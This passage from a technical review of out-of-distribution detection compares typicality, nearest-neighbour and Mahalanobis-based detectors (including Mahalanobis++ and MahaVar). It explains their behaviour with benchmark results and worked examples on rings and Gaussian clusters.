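The typicality test works much better on batches than on single inputs. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2024), in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, build a batch for each input out of its nearest neighbours:

1. Train a network with a supervised contrastive loss, and fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class.
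2. Along each principal axis of each Gaussian, compute the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. Record the mean and standard deviation of this quantity over the training data.
3. For a new input, form a group of K = 10 from its nearest neighbours among the other test inputs.
4. For every member and every axis, measure how many standard deviations the quantity in step 2 lies from its training mean. Square these deviations and add them up.
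5. Repeat for each class, and use the smallest total as the detection score.

This test is barely sensitive to inputs that are too close to the centre, although it looks two-sided. If the features are Gaussian, the squared deviation in step 4 averages 1 for ID inputs but is only 0.5 at the centre, so the centre is scored as more typical than an average ID input. The paper's pseudocode omits the square in step 2, which reduces the total to the sum of the group's squared Mahalanobis distances. With either formula, the main novelty is pooling evidence across neighbours.

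With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, this method had an AUROC of 0.898 on SVHN, compared with 0.828 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.818 for SSD+. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, their scores were much closer, at 0.755, 0.739 and 0.747 respectively. The nearest-neighbour detector used k = 10 in this comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues had chosen k = 200 for CIFAR-100. When the ID data was Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, all three methods were close to chance on four of the five OOD sets.

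Taking the neighbours from the test data removes the need to keep the training data, which helps in fields such as healthcare where privacy matters. But it only works if the test data contains many OOD inputs. In a test with 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and 10,000 SVHN images, Keshtmand and colleagues found that on average 94% of an SVHN image's neighbours were OOD. If a single SVHN image arrived among thousands of ID images, all of its neighbours would be ID, which would weaken the evidence that it is OOD.

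### COMBOOD

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, each computed from different features. The nearest-neighbour part uses normalised feature vectors, as in the deep nearest-neighbour detector. The Mahalanobis part uses only two numbers from each activation layer of the network, the largest and smallest input values. These extremes restore some of the information about magnitude that normalisation removes.

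After a transformation that makes the extremes more symmetric, the method fits one mean and one covariance to all the training data, without class labels. It adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the covariance, which keeps the inverse stable. The detection score, which is high for familiar inputs, is

−√d log r − ½D² + constant,

where D is the Mahalanobis distance and d is the number of features. Rajasekaran and colleagues add the two parts without weights, to avoid an arbitrary choice. But √d acts as a weight. In the logarithm of the nearest-neighbour density estimate, log r is multiplied by about d, which is 512 for the ResNet-18 in their tests, and here the multiplier is only 22.6.

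The table gives average AUROCs. The ImageNet rows use the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, which counts iNaturalist as near-OOD.

| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis part | Nearest neighbours | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
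| ImageNet | Near | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The combination helps most where the Mahalanobis part is strong. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the Mahalanobis part alone scored 0.988, nearest neighbours alone scored 0.842, and COMBOOD scored 0.977. Where the Mahalanobis part is weak, as in the near-OOD test on CIFAR-100, it lowers the combined score. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the way they combine the two parts doesn't adapt to the data.

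### Memory, speed and the choice of k

Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while a covariance matrix of the same features takes about 17 megabytes. Searching the full set was still fast. Sun and colleagues measured a total of 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for the softmax baseline and 35.8 for their Mahalanobis detector.

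They also used a random 1% of the training images, reducing k from 1,000 to 10 to match. The average FPR95 on the contrastive network rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the search added no measurable time. Reducing k in proportion to n keeps k/n the same, so the ball around an input has to hold the same share of the probability and its radius stays about the same.

The best k differs between datasets. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A small k makes the distance noisy, while a large one can extend the ball beyond a single class. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 training images per class, so if k is much larger than that, even an input in the middle of a class may have images from other classes among its k nearest neighbours. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

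LOF can change more erratically with k. In an example by Breunig and colleagues with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points, points in the smallest cluster are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35, and points in the middle cluster become outliers at k = 45. Whether a group of 35 points is a small class or a set of anomalies depends on the application. Breunig and colleagues suggest computing LOF for a range of k, starting at 10 or more, and taking the maximum for each point.

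### Do distances still mean anything in high dimensions?

In high dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. If all 2,048 coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, the distance between two random points averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 1, so almost all distances lie between 60 and 68. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* explains that the absolute gap between the nearest and farthest distances doesn't grow as fast as the nearest distance, although it doesn't vanish.

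Whether distances between points become nearly equal as the dimension grows depends on how the coordinates are related. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, study when nearest neighbours remain meaningful in arbitrarily high dimensions, including when hidden factors drive many coordinates at once. Suppose one such factor adds either +1 or −1 to all d coordinates, on top of independent standard normal noise. Two points are typically √(2d) apart if they share the same factor value and √(6d) apart if they don't. The ratio of these distances is about 1.7 however large d becomes.

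Feature vectors from a classifier are more like this second case, because training makes many features vary together with the class. Distances can then separate classes very well but give little information about differences within a class. More data helps little with these finer differences if the features vary in many independent directions. For a fixed k, halving r in 512 such directions would take 2^512 times as many training examples.

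## What does a Mahalanobis detector measure, and when does it work?

Where a nearest-neighbour detector stores training feature vectors, a Mahalanobis detector keeps only one or more means and a covariance. It assumes that feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, whose log-density is

log p(h) = −½ (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π,

where μ is the mean, Σ the covariance and d the number of features. Only the first term depends on h. Multiplying it by −2 gives the squared Mahalanobis distance:

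D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

The Gaussian density falls as D² grows, so a Mahalanobis detector amounts to a likelihood test on feature vectors. It also gives its most in-distribution scores to points near the mean, where almost no samples fall. For samples from the Gaussian, D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). With 512 features, nearly all samples have a D² between 416 and 608, while the mean itself has a D² of zero.

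### Three ways to fit the Gaussian

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the original detector in 2018. It gives each class its own mean μ_c but assumes that all classes have the same covariance. As Müller and Hein (2025) set out in *Mahalanobis++*, Σ is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs, where μ_c is the mean of the input's own class. The detection score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

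D²_class = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues used features from several layers, while most later versions use only the feature vector just before the last layer.

The label-free version fits one mean μ₀ and one covariance Σ₀ to all the training inputs together, and uses

D²₀ = (h − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀).

In 2021, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version for near-OOD detection, the difference D²_class − D²₀. Apart from a constant, the negative of this difference is twice the logarithm of the nearest class's Gaussian density divided by the overall Gaussian density, so this is another score that divides by a background density.

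Suppose two equally common classes have means (6, 0) and (−6, 0). Within each class, the variance is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The overall mean is (0, 0). The overall variance in the first direction is 4 + 36 = 40, because the variance between the class means adds to the variance within each class. The overall variance in the second direction is still 0.25.

| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest class mean | D²_class | D²₀ | Relative |
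|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (9, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.03 | 0.23 |
| (6, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The point (9, 0) is further from the class mean than (6, 1.5) in ordinary distance, but its D²_class is lower because each class varies more along the first coordinate. The label-free distance is zero at (0, 0) because its single wide Gaussian is centred in the empty space between the classes. The relative distance is the same at (6, 1.5) as at the class mean, so it does not reflect the unusual second coordinate.

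### Linear maps and the relative distance

Likelihood, nearest-neighbour distance and the score-curvature ratio can all rank inputs differently when the coordinates change. The ranking by D² survives any invertible linear change. If we replace every h with Ah + b, the offset z = h − μ becomes Az and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so

(Az)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Az) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z.

Linear maps don't change Mahalanobis distances, so rotating the features or putting them all on the same scale has no effect on a Mahalanobis detector. Linear maps also preserve likelihood rankings, because they only add a constant to log p. Only nonlinear maps can change those rankings.

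This invariance also explains why the relative distance did not depend on the second coordinate. We can choose coordinates in which Σ is the identity matrix, so the overall covariance is the identity plus the covariance of the class means. D²_class and D²₀ then contain the same term in any direction perpendicular to all the differences between class means, and subtraction removes it. With C classes, at most C − 1 directions remain. For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, the relative distance therefore depends on at most nine linear combinations of them.

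Discarding the other directions can improve detection a great deal. Suppose there are 2,000 features and the OOD inputs are shifted by 8 standard deviations along one direction. The shift adds 64 to D² on average, but D² has a standard deviation of about 63 across ID inputs. The AUROC is therefore only about 0.76, even if the detector uses the exact mean and covariance. A detector that used only a few directions, including the shifted one, would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The relative distance has this advantage if unfamiliar classes differ from the training data in the same ways that the training classes differ from one another, but it can miss classes that differ in other ways.

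### Narrow directions and scarce data

Let u₁, …, u_d be the principal directions of Σ and λ₁, …, λ_d the variances along them. Then

D² = (u₁ · z)²/λ₁ + … + (u_d · z)²/λ_d.

Every term averages 1 over ID inputs, but OOD inputs need not follow the same pattern of variances. A deviation of a given size counts 10,000 times as much in a direction with variance 0.01 as in one with variance 100. Directions in which the training data hardly varies can therefore dominate the distance for OOD inputs.

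The directions in which features vary least are often useful for detection. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) added directions one at a time, starting with the narrowest. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, FPR95 was lowest with only the narrower half. A larger average separation between ID and OOD distances didn't guarantee better detection. One network had a larger separation than a closely related network, but its FPR95 was equal or higher.

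The weights 1/λ also make the detector sensitive to errors in the smallest variances. After subtracting C class means from n training vectors, the covariance has at most n − C directions with non-zero variance. If there are more features than that, some λ are zero and Σ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant ε to each diagonal entry, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* does with ε = 0.00001. This limits every weight to at most 1/ε, but D² is no longer invariant to linear maps, because the effect of ε depends on the scale of the features.

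Even with more samples than features, the estimate can be poor. For Gaussian data, D² averages d over the training inputs but about d/(1 − d/n) over new ones. With 2,000 features and 5,000 samples, that is 2,000 for training inputs and about 3,300 for new inputs from the same distribution. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) simulated this case. The detector could recognise OOD inputs only at a distance D of more than 62, or more than 50 with 20,000 samples. The training inputs lie at about 45. With 5,000 samples, the detector could not separate new ID data from OOD data shifted by 8 standard deviations. It did better with 50,000, though the limit of 0.76 still applies.

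Sharing one covariance among the classes eases the shortage of training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a separate covariance for each class would have no inverse in a network with 512 features, whereas a shared one uses all 50,000 images. Maciejewski and colleagues compared shared covariances, separate covariances, variances alone and plain Euclidean distance on real networks, and found that none was best in every case.

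### Are the classes Gaussian, with equal covariances?

ImageNet has far more training images, so a shortage of data is less of a problem there, but the detector's results still vary widely between networks. Müller and Hein looked for the cause in SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 features and an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1%. Its FPR95 on NINCO, the hand-checked OOD set, was 58.2%. A vision transformer (ViT) trained with "augreg", a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, had a lower accuracy, 84.5%, but also a lower FPR95, 31.3%.

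If each class is Gaussian, the squared length of its feature vectors should stay close to tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖², just as the samples in the 3,072-dimensional example stayed close to a shell. Müller and Hein drew samples from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real feature vectors. The real lengths varied far more than the sampled ones in SwinV2-B, both within and between classes, but varied roughly as expected in the augreg network.

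The covariances also differed between classes. Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance along random directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg network, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 50% in SwinV2-B and 20% in the augreg network.

These violations make D² depend heavily on the length of h. In SwinV2-B, long feature vectors had large distances and short ones had small distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. For example, in coordinates where Σ is the identity matrix, with 1,000 features and a class mean of length 10, ID vectors have a D² of about 1,000 and a length of about 33. An OOD vector of length 33 at right angles to the class mean has a D² of 33² + 10² = 1,189, which is high enough to flag. If its length is only 15, it lies in the empty region around the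 mean, and its D² is 325, lower than for any ID vector.

Earlier tests had found that Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept black or single-colour images. Müller and Hein traced this to the small activations that such images produce. Flow models had the same problem.

### Mahalanobis++

As a remedy, Müller and Hein propose dividing every feature vector by its length, ‖h‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Linear maps can't change D², but this operation can, because dividing each vector by its own length is nonlinear. Nearest-neighbour detectors already used this normalisation. Afterwards, the lengths are all equal, the features look closer to Gaussian, and the mean squared difference in variance for SwinV2-B falls from 0.26 to 0.12.

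They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD sets. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent, with "++" for normalised features.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative++ | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 | 40.0 |
| ViT-B, augreg, pretrained | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 67.8 |
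| ResNet-50, contrastive | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 63.7 | 47.0 |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 |

Normalisation improved the class-based version on 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the methods on 30. The average gain was 7.6 points, or 6.6 without the contrastively trained ResNet-50, whose gain was unusually large. Normalisation did not improve results on the ordinary ResNet-50 or two augreg networks. Feature lengths in the augreg networks were already well behaved, so normalising them corrected little and discarded information.

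On NINCO alone, Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 by an average of 10.9 points, and SwinV2-B improved from 58.2% to 31.3%. Another 17 tests used simple synthetic images and counted an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. Ordinary Mahalanobis failed 10 of them on a SwinV2 network and 14 on a ViT, while Mahalanobis++ failed none. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

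Even after normalisation, the assumptions don't hold exactly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the ID images that SwinV2-B wrongly flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. If images from every class were equally likely to be flagged, they would come from around 900 classes.

Mahalanobis++ slightly outperforms nearest neighbours on the contrastive ResNet-50. Sun and colleagues, however, found that nearest neighbours far outperformed SSD+, which also normalises its features, on a similarly trained network. The two comparisons use different OOD sets, and neither settles which kind of detector is better.

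### Predicting success from the training data

Janiak and colleagues asked whether the ID feature vectors alone could show where a Mahalanobis detector will work. They compared 22 image transformers that differed in size, pretraining and fine-tuning, from families including ViT, DeiT3, EVA02, BEiTv2, CLIP and DINOv2. With ImageNet as the ID data, the class-based detector's average FPR95 ranged from 25.3% to 56.5% across these networks. A network's classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the detector worked on it.

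The relative distance narrowed the range of FPR95 to between 26.9% and 45.0%. It helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, lowering FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7% on one EVA02 network. But on DINOv2, which was trained without labels, it raised FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4%.

They measured two properties of the training features:

- The spectral slope, s, describes how quickly the variances within classes fall off. Sort the variances λ₁, λ₂, … from largest to smallest, and fit a straight line to log λ_i against i. A steep slope means that most of the variation lies in a few directions.
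- The average local intrinsic dimension, m, counts the directions in which the data spread out locally, estimated here from nearest-neighbour distances.

Their predictor is the product P = m|s|, and networks with a lower P tended to have a lower FPR95. The rank correlation between P and FPR95, which would be 1 if both ranked the networks in the same order, was 0.85 for the class-based distance, 0.72 for the relative distance and 0.74 for the label-free one.

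This strong relationship probably overstates how well P would predict results on new networks, because Janiak and colleagues chose this product after examining many other measures of the same features, and several of the networks are variants of one another. Their explanation is also incomplete. They describe a balance in which features with a low local dimension need a steep slope, while features with a high one can have a shallow slope. But lowering either quantity lowers the product, so a low product does not show that the two are balanced.

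They then made normalisation adjustable by dividing h by ‖h‖^β, the same operation as FOLD's partial normalisation. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Values above 1 reverse the order of lengths, so the longest vectors become the shortest, and negative values increase the differences in length. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative.

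The 2025 version of the work predicted β with a regression trained on other OOD datasets. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, which the same three researchers presented at ICML 2026, uses only ID data. It computes P for a range of β and chooses the β at the most pronounced turning point, which is usually a maximum. A lower P is better when comparing networks, so this rule needs a separate justification. The main evidence for it is that it works slightly better than a fixed β.

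| Average FPR95 (%), 12 networks and 5 OOD sets | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based distance | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Relative distance | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

Choosing β instead of fixing it at 1 lowered the class-based distance's near-OOD FPR95 from 59.0% to 57.8% and its far-OOD FPR95 from 20.6% to 20.2%. In a wider comparison on 21 networks, FPR95 averaged 40.4% without normalisation, 37.6% with β = 1 and 37.2% with the chosen β, so most of the improvement came from normalising rather than from choosing β. Choosing β also avoided the harm that full normalisation causes on augreg networks. For one of them, FPR95 was 35.7% without normalisation, 38.7% with β = 1 and 35.8% with the chosen β. On a large EVA02 network, the chosen β was worse than both no normalisation and β = 1. Janiak and colleagues note that they tested only vision networks with ImageNet as the ID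 data.

### Distances to the other classes

D²_class uses only the nearest class and ignores the distances to the rest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found that an ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while the distances for an OOD input are more alike. Their detection score, written so that high values mean OOD, is

min_c D²_c − α Var_c(D²_c),

where D²_c is the squared distance to class c after normalisation, Var_c is the variance of these distances across the classes, and α sets the weight of the variance.

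Suppose the squared distances to four classes are 4, 12, 12 and 12 for one input, and 4, 6, 6 and 8 for another. The nearest distance is 4 in both cases, but the variances are 12 and 2. With α = 0.1, the detection scores are 2.8 and 3.8, so the second input looks less familiar.

Kim and Yoon explain the pattern through neural collapse, a tendency late in training for the feature vectors of each class to gather tightly around their mean and for the class means to become equally far apart. If this collapse is complete and ordinary distances replace Mahalanobis distances, the variance is proportional to the squared length of h's projection onto the subspace spanned by the class means. MahaVar's extra term therefore resembles GradPCA, but uses feature vectors instead of gradients.

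The table gives average AUROCs. The ImageNet results are averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B.

| ID data | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| ImageNet | 0.802 | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.834 |

The variance adds much less than normalisation does. On ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of only 0.599 on its own. The improvement depends on the number of features, because a thousand class means can be equally far apart only if there are at least 999 features. ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have enough features, gained 0.012 each, while ViT-B, which has 768, gained 0.003. Kim and Yoon tuned α on validation sets that include OOD images, whereas Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune.

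Training a network to form tighter classes does not always improve detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* tested this on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each feature vector and its class centre. In the detector, a small network combines a Mahalanobis distance, computed on normalised features from an early and a late layer, with the similarity to the closest class mean and the uncertainty of the prediction. The average AUROC over SVHN, 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and random noise was 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it. The proposed explanation is that very tight clusters distort the covariance.

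Using only the late layer gave 0.927. This version appears to include CenterLoss, in which case the early layer adds about 0.010. Both differences come from a single training run, and the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across five runs of the CenterLoss version, so they are weak evidence that CenterLoss does harm or that the early layer helps. The small network also learned from SVHN images separate from those in the test, but the CenterLoss version did no worse on SVHN without them (AUROC 0.922 without, 0.916 with).

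## Which anomalies does a covariance miss and a local detector catch?

A covariance doesn't show where the data has gaps, so a point in an empty region can have the same Mahalanobis distance as a point in a crowded one. Small artificial datasets are useful for studying this because their densities have exact formulas. Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculations from such formulas, not results from published experiments.

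### The empty centre of a ring

Suppose the training data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane. Their mean is the centre, their variance is ½ in each direction, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) is therefore 2(x² + y²), which is 2 everywhere on the circle and 0 at the centre. A detector that flags large distances scores the centre as the least anomalous point, although no data lie near it.

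The coordinates depend on each other, since x² + y² = 1, but a covariance captures only straight-line relationships. A nearest-neighbour detector can flag the centre of the ring because it is far from every training point. With 1,000 evenly spaced training points, a point on the ring has ten neighbours within about 0.03, while the centre's nearest neighbour is at a distance of 1.

The score-curvature ratio, T, does not separate the exact centre of the ring from the ring itself, but it does separate points near the centre. Suppose a diffusion model learns the density of the ring after adding noise with standard deviation 0.1. The gradient is zero at the exact centre, where contributions from all sides cancel, and also along the crest of the ring, so T = 0 in both places. The density curvature κ is about −9,800 at the centre and +100 on the ring, but T multiplies κ by the squared gradient,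 which removes the difference. In practice, the detector adds noise to the input before computing T, which moves the input off the exact centre. At a distance of 0.1 from the centre, T is about −9, whereas points on the noisy ring almost never have a negative T.

The local intrinsic dimension also identifies the centre. Kamkari and colleagues use a circle as their example of one-dimensional data in a plane. Around a point on the circle, the gradients all lie along the radius, which is one independent direction, so the estimated dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. Around the centre, the gradients point outwards in every direction, which gives two independent directions and an estimate of 2 − 2 = 0.

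### When a small distance is suspicious

A two-sided test on Mahalanobis distance fixes the failure at the centre of the ring without any local information. Every ring point has a squared distance of exactly 2, so the test flags the centre, where the distance is 0, as too low.

*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) compared two detectors on 1,400 points in 20 dimensions, with 15 of the points placed very close to the mean. A robust version of the Mahalanobis distance, which limits the influence of outliers on the estimated mean and covariance, flagged none of the 15. A typicality test flagged all of them. In two dimensions, the two methods gave nearly the same results. For a fitted Gaussian, this typicality test is a two-sided test on the Mahalanobis distance. It caught the 15 points because it also flags small distances, and it used no more local information than the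 robust Mahalanobis method.

Being close to average in every respect is unusual. Vowels recounts a United States Air Force study of 4,063 men, none of whom was within 30% of the average on all ten body measurements. In clinical trials, unusually low variation can indicate fabricated data. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to use squared Mahalanobis distance to find inliers as well as outliers. The software described in JMP's *Multivariate Inliers and Outliers* plots the distance on a logarithmic scale to make small values easier to examine.

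Nearest-neighbour detectors flag only points that are too far from the data, so in high dimensions they can also miss anomalies near the mean. Two samples from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are typically about 14.1 apart, but the mean is only about 10 from a typical sample. The mean therefore gets a lower anomaly score than a typical sample does.

A two-sided test fails if the input is too central in only a few of many directions. Suppose the ring gains 98 independent standard normal coordinates, and the test point at its centre has ordinary values for them. The point's squared Mahalanobis distance averages 98, compared with 100 for ID points, and the standard deviation is about 14. Neither a one-sided nor a two-sided test can detect the point, even though the centre of the ring is as empty as before.

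### A point between two clusters

The same problem arises when the data form separate clusters, as a classifier's features often do. Take two equally common Gaussian clusters in d = 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres at +a and −a on the first axis. The test point lies midway between them, at x₁ = 0, and its other 99 coordinates are typical draws from a standard normal.

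The label-free covariance includes the distance between the clusters as variance, giving 1 + a² along the first axis. The test point's squared distance averages 99, all of it from the other axes, compared with 100 for ID points, however far apart the clusters are. At a = 4, the AUROC is about 0.48.

On the first axis, the log-density gradient is

u₁ = −x₁ + a tanh(ax₁),

and the density curvature over all 100 dimensions is

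κ = d − a² sech²(ax₁).

At the midpoint, u₁ = 0 and κ = d − a². The other coordinates contribute about 99 to the squared gradient, so T ≈ 99/(100 − a²). For ID points, T averages about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

At a = 4, T is 1.18 at the midpoint, only 1.3 standard deviations above the ID average. The two groups overlap heavily, and a two-sided test on T has an AUROC of about 0.70. At a = 8, T is 2.75, 12 standard deviations above the average. As a approaches 10, κ approaches zero and T becomes very large. Above a = 10, T is negative (−2.25 at a = 12). A two-sided test can still flag these values, but small errors in κ can change them drastically.

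The next table compares several detectors at the midpoint. The nearest-neighbour figures assume 10,000 training points and k = 50.

| Standard deviations above the ID average | a = 4 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free Mahalanobis | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Class-based Mahalanobis | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 11 | 45 |
| Exact −log p | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Score-curvature ratio, T | 1.3 | 12 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.6 | 4 |

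If each cluster is a class, using the class labels mostly fixes the covariance's failure to detect these anomalies. The class-based squared distance is a² + 99, or about 163 at a = 8. The relative distance works even better because it subtracts the label-free distance, which cancels the contribution of the 99 ordinary coordinates. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that the relative distance closely follows the log-odds that a point is an inlier under a mixture of Gaussians with a shared covariance. The two-cluster example meets that assumption exactly, but real features often do not.

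The nearest-neighbour detector cannot easily distinguish the midpoint from an ID point at a = 4. The typical distance from the midpoint to a training point is about 14.7, compared with 14.1 between two points in the same cluster. The 50th nearest neighbour is about 12.4 from the midpoint and 12.1 from an ID point. The midpoint is equally close to both clusters, so it has twice as many candidates for a near neighbour as an ID point does.

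Most of the improvement over the label-free covariance comes from using a density with two clusters. The exact log-density does almost as well as class-based Mahalanobis distance and requires no derivatives. Curvature adds a lot only when the clusters are very far apart.

Fitting one Gaussian per class requires labels, which are not always available. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that this approach helps in text classification, but that the features in text generation also form several groups, which a single Gaussian fits poorly. One label-free alternative is to make the Mahalanobis distance local by giving more weight to the training points near the input, as in *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024). The result behaves like the usual Mahalanobis distance when the weighting is wide and like the density when it is narrow.

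### How density curvature and classifier uncertainty are related

Density curvature and loss curvature are different quantities, but in this example one determines the other. If both clusters have identity covariance, the log-density is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² + L(x) + constant,

where L is the energy of the best linear classifier for the two clusters. The first term contributes d to κ, so κ equals d minus the trace of the Hessian of L. That trace is FOLD's detection score. Density curvature therefore drops exactly where the classifier becomes uncertain.

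Both signals appear only in a thin slice around the midpoint. At a = 8 and x₁ = 0.5, the input is still 7.5 standard deviations from the nearest cluster, but the classifier is already 99.97% confident of its class, and FOLD's trace has fallen from 64 to 0.09. T is still 1.55, about four standard deviations above average, because the gradient is now large. This gives T an advantage over loss curvature here.

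### One unusual direction among many

T is a ratio of two sums over all directions, so the other directions dilute an anomaly confined to one. In the two-cluster example, the class-based Mahalanobis distance at the midpoint is (a² − 1)/√(2d) standard deviations above average. For T, this expression is multiplied by d/(d − a²), which is close to 1 when d is much larger than a². In that case, T behaves almost exactly like the class-based distance, except that it needs no labels.

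With a = 8, raising the number of dimensions from 100 to 1,000 reduces the signal in T from 12 standard deviations to 1.5. The class-based distance falls from 4.5 to 1.4. The relative distance stays at 45, but this depends on the anomaly lying along the axis that separates the classes. If the test point instead belongs to one of the clusters but has a second coordinate of 10, the class-based distance and T are both about seven standard deviations above average in 100 dimensions, while the relative distance doesn't change.

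*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) shows the same dilution in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. The two classes were centered at ±1 on one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the OOD points were at ±3, beyond the clusters instead of between them. The class-based distance had an AUROC of 0.831, which matches the earlier calculation for a shift of eight standard deviations along one direction in 1,024 dimensions. The relative distance separated the groups perfectly. Loss curvature would miss the OOD points because the best classifier is even more confident at ±3 than at the class means.

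A network trained on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. CIFAR-10 images differed from in-distribution images mainly along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance but did not separate the two groups. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

Keeping the directions separate avoids the dilution. In the example with clusters at a = 4 in 100 dimensions, if a quarter of the clusters' variance is noise added by a diffusion-based detector, Miyasawa's identity gives the uncertainty about the clean input. Along the first axis, it is 0.19 at an ID point and 1.19 at the midpoint. The trace, which sums it over all directions, only rises from 18.75 to 19.75. EigenScore uses only the most uncertain directions, so it would have a much clearer signal than the trace.

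### Learned densities are smoother than real ones

These calculations use the exact density, but a diffusion model has to learn its gradient. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on a single variable with clusters at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Halfway between neighbouring clusters, the true gradient rises from about −200 to +200 over a distance of roughly 0.02. The network learned a gentler slope and generated some points in the gaps, where the true density is practically zero. None of the points generated with the true gradient fell in the gaps.

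A gentler slope keeps κ closer to its ordinary value, so T at a real midpoint should be less extreme than the formula predicts. The gentler slope may also make the instability near κ = 0 less common. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that networks smooth the gradient even without explicit regularisation, including when the data lie on simple curved surfaces.

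*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) measures how the curvature changes from place to place, using the second derivative of the gradient. This second derivative was close to zero at the clusters and large between them, but weaker in the learned gradient than in the true one. Sharpening the learned gradient reduced the number of points generated between one-dimensional clusters from 250 to 28 out of 100,000. On images of simple shapes, it reduced the share with impossible combinations from 6.0% to 2.1%, but increased the share of blank images from 1.3% to 5.3%.

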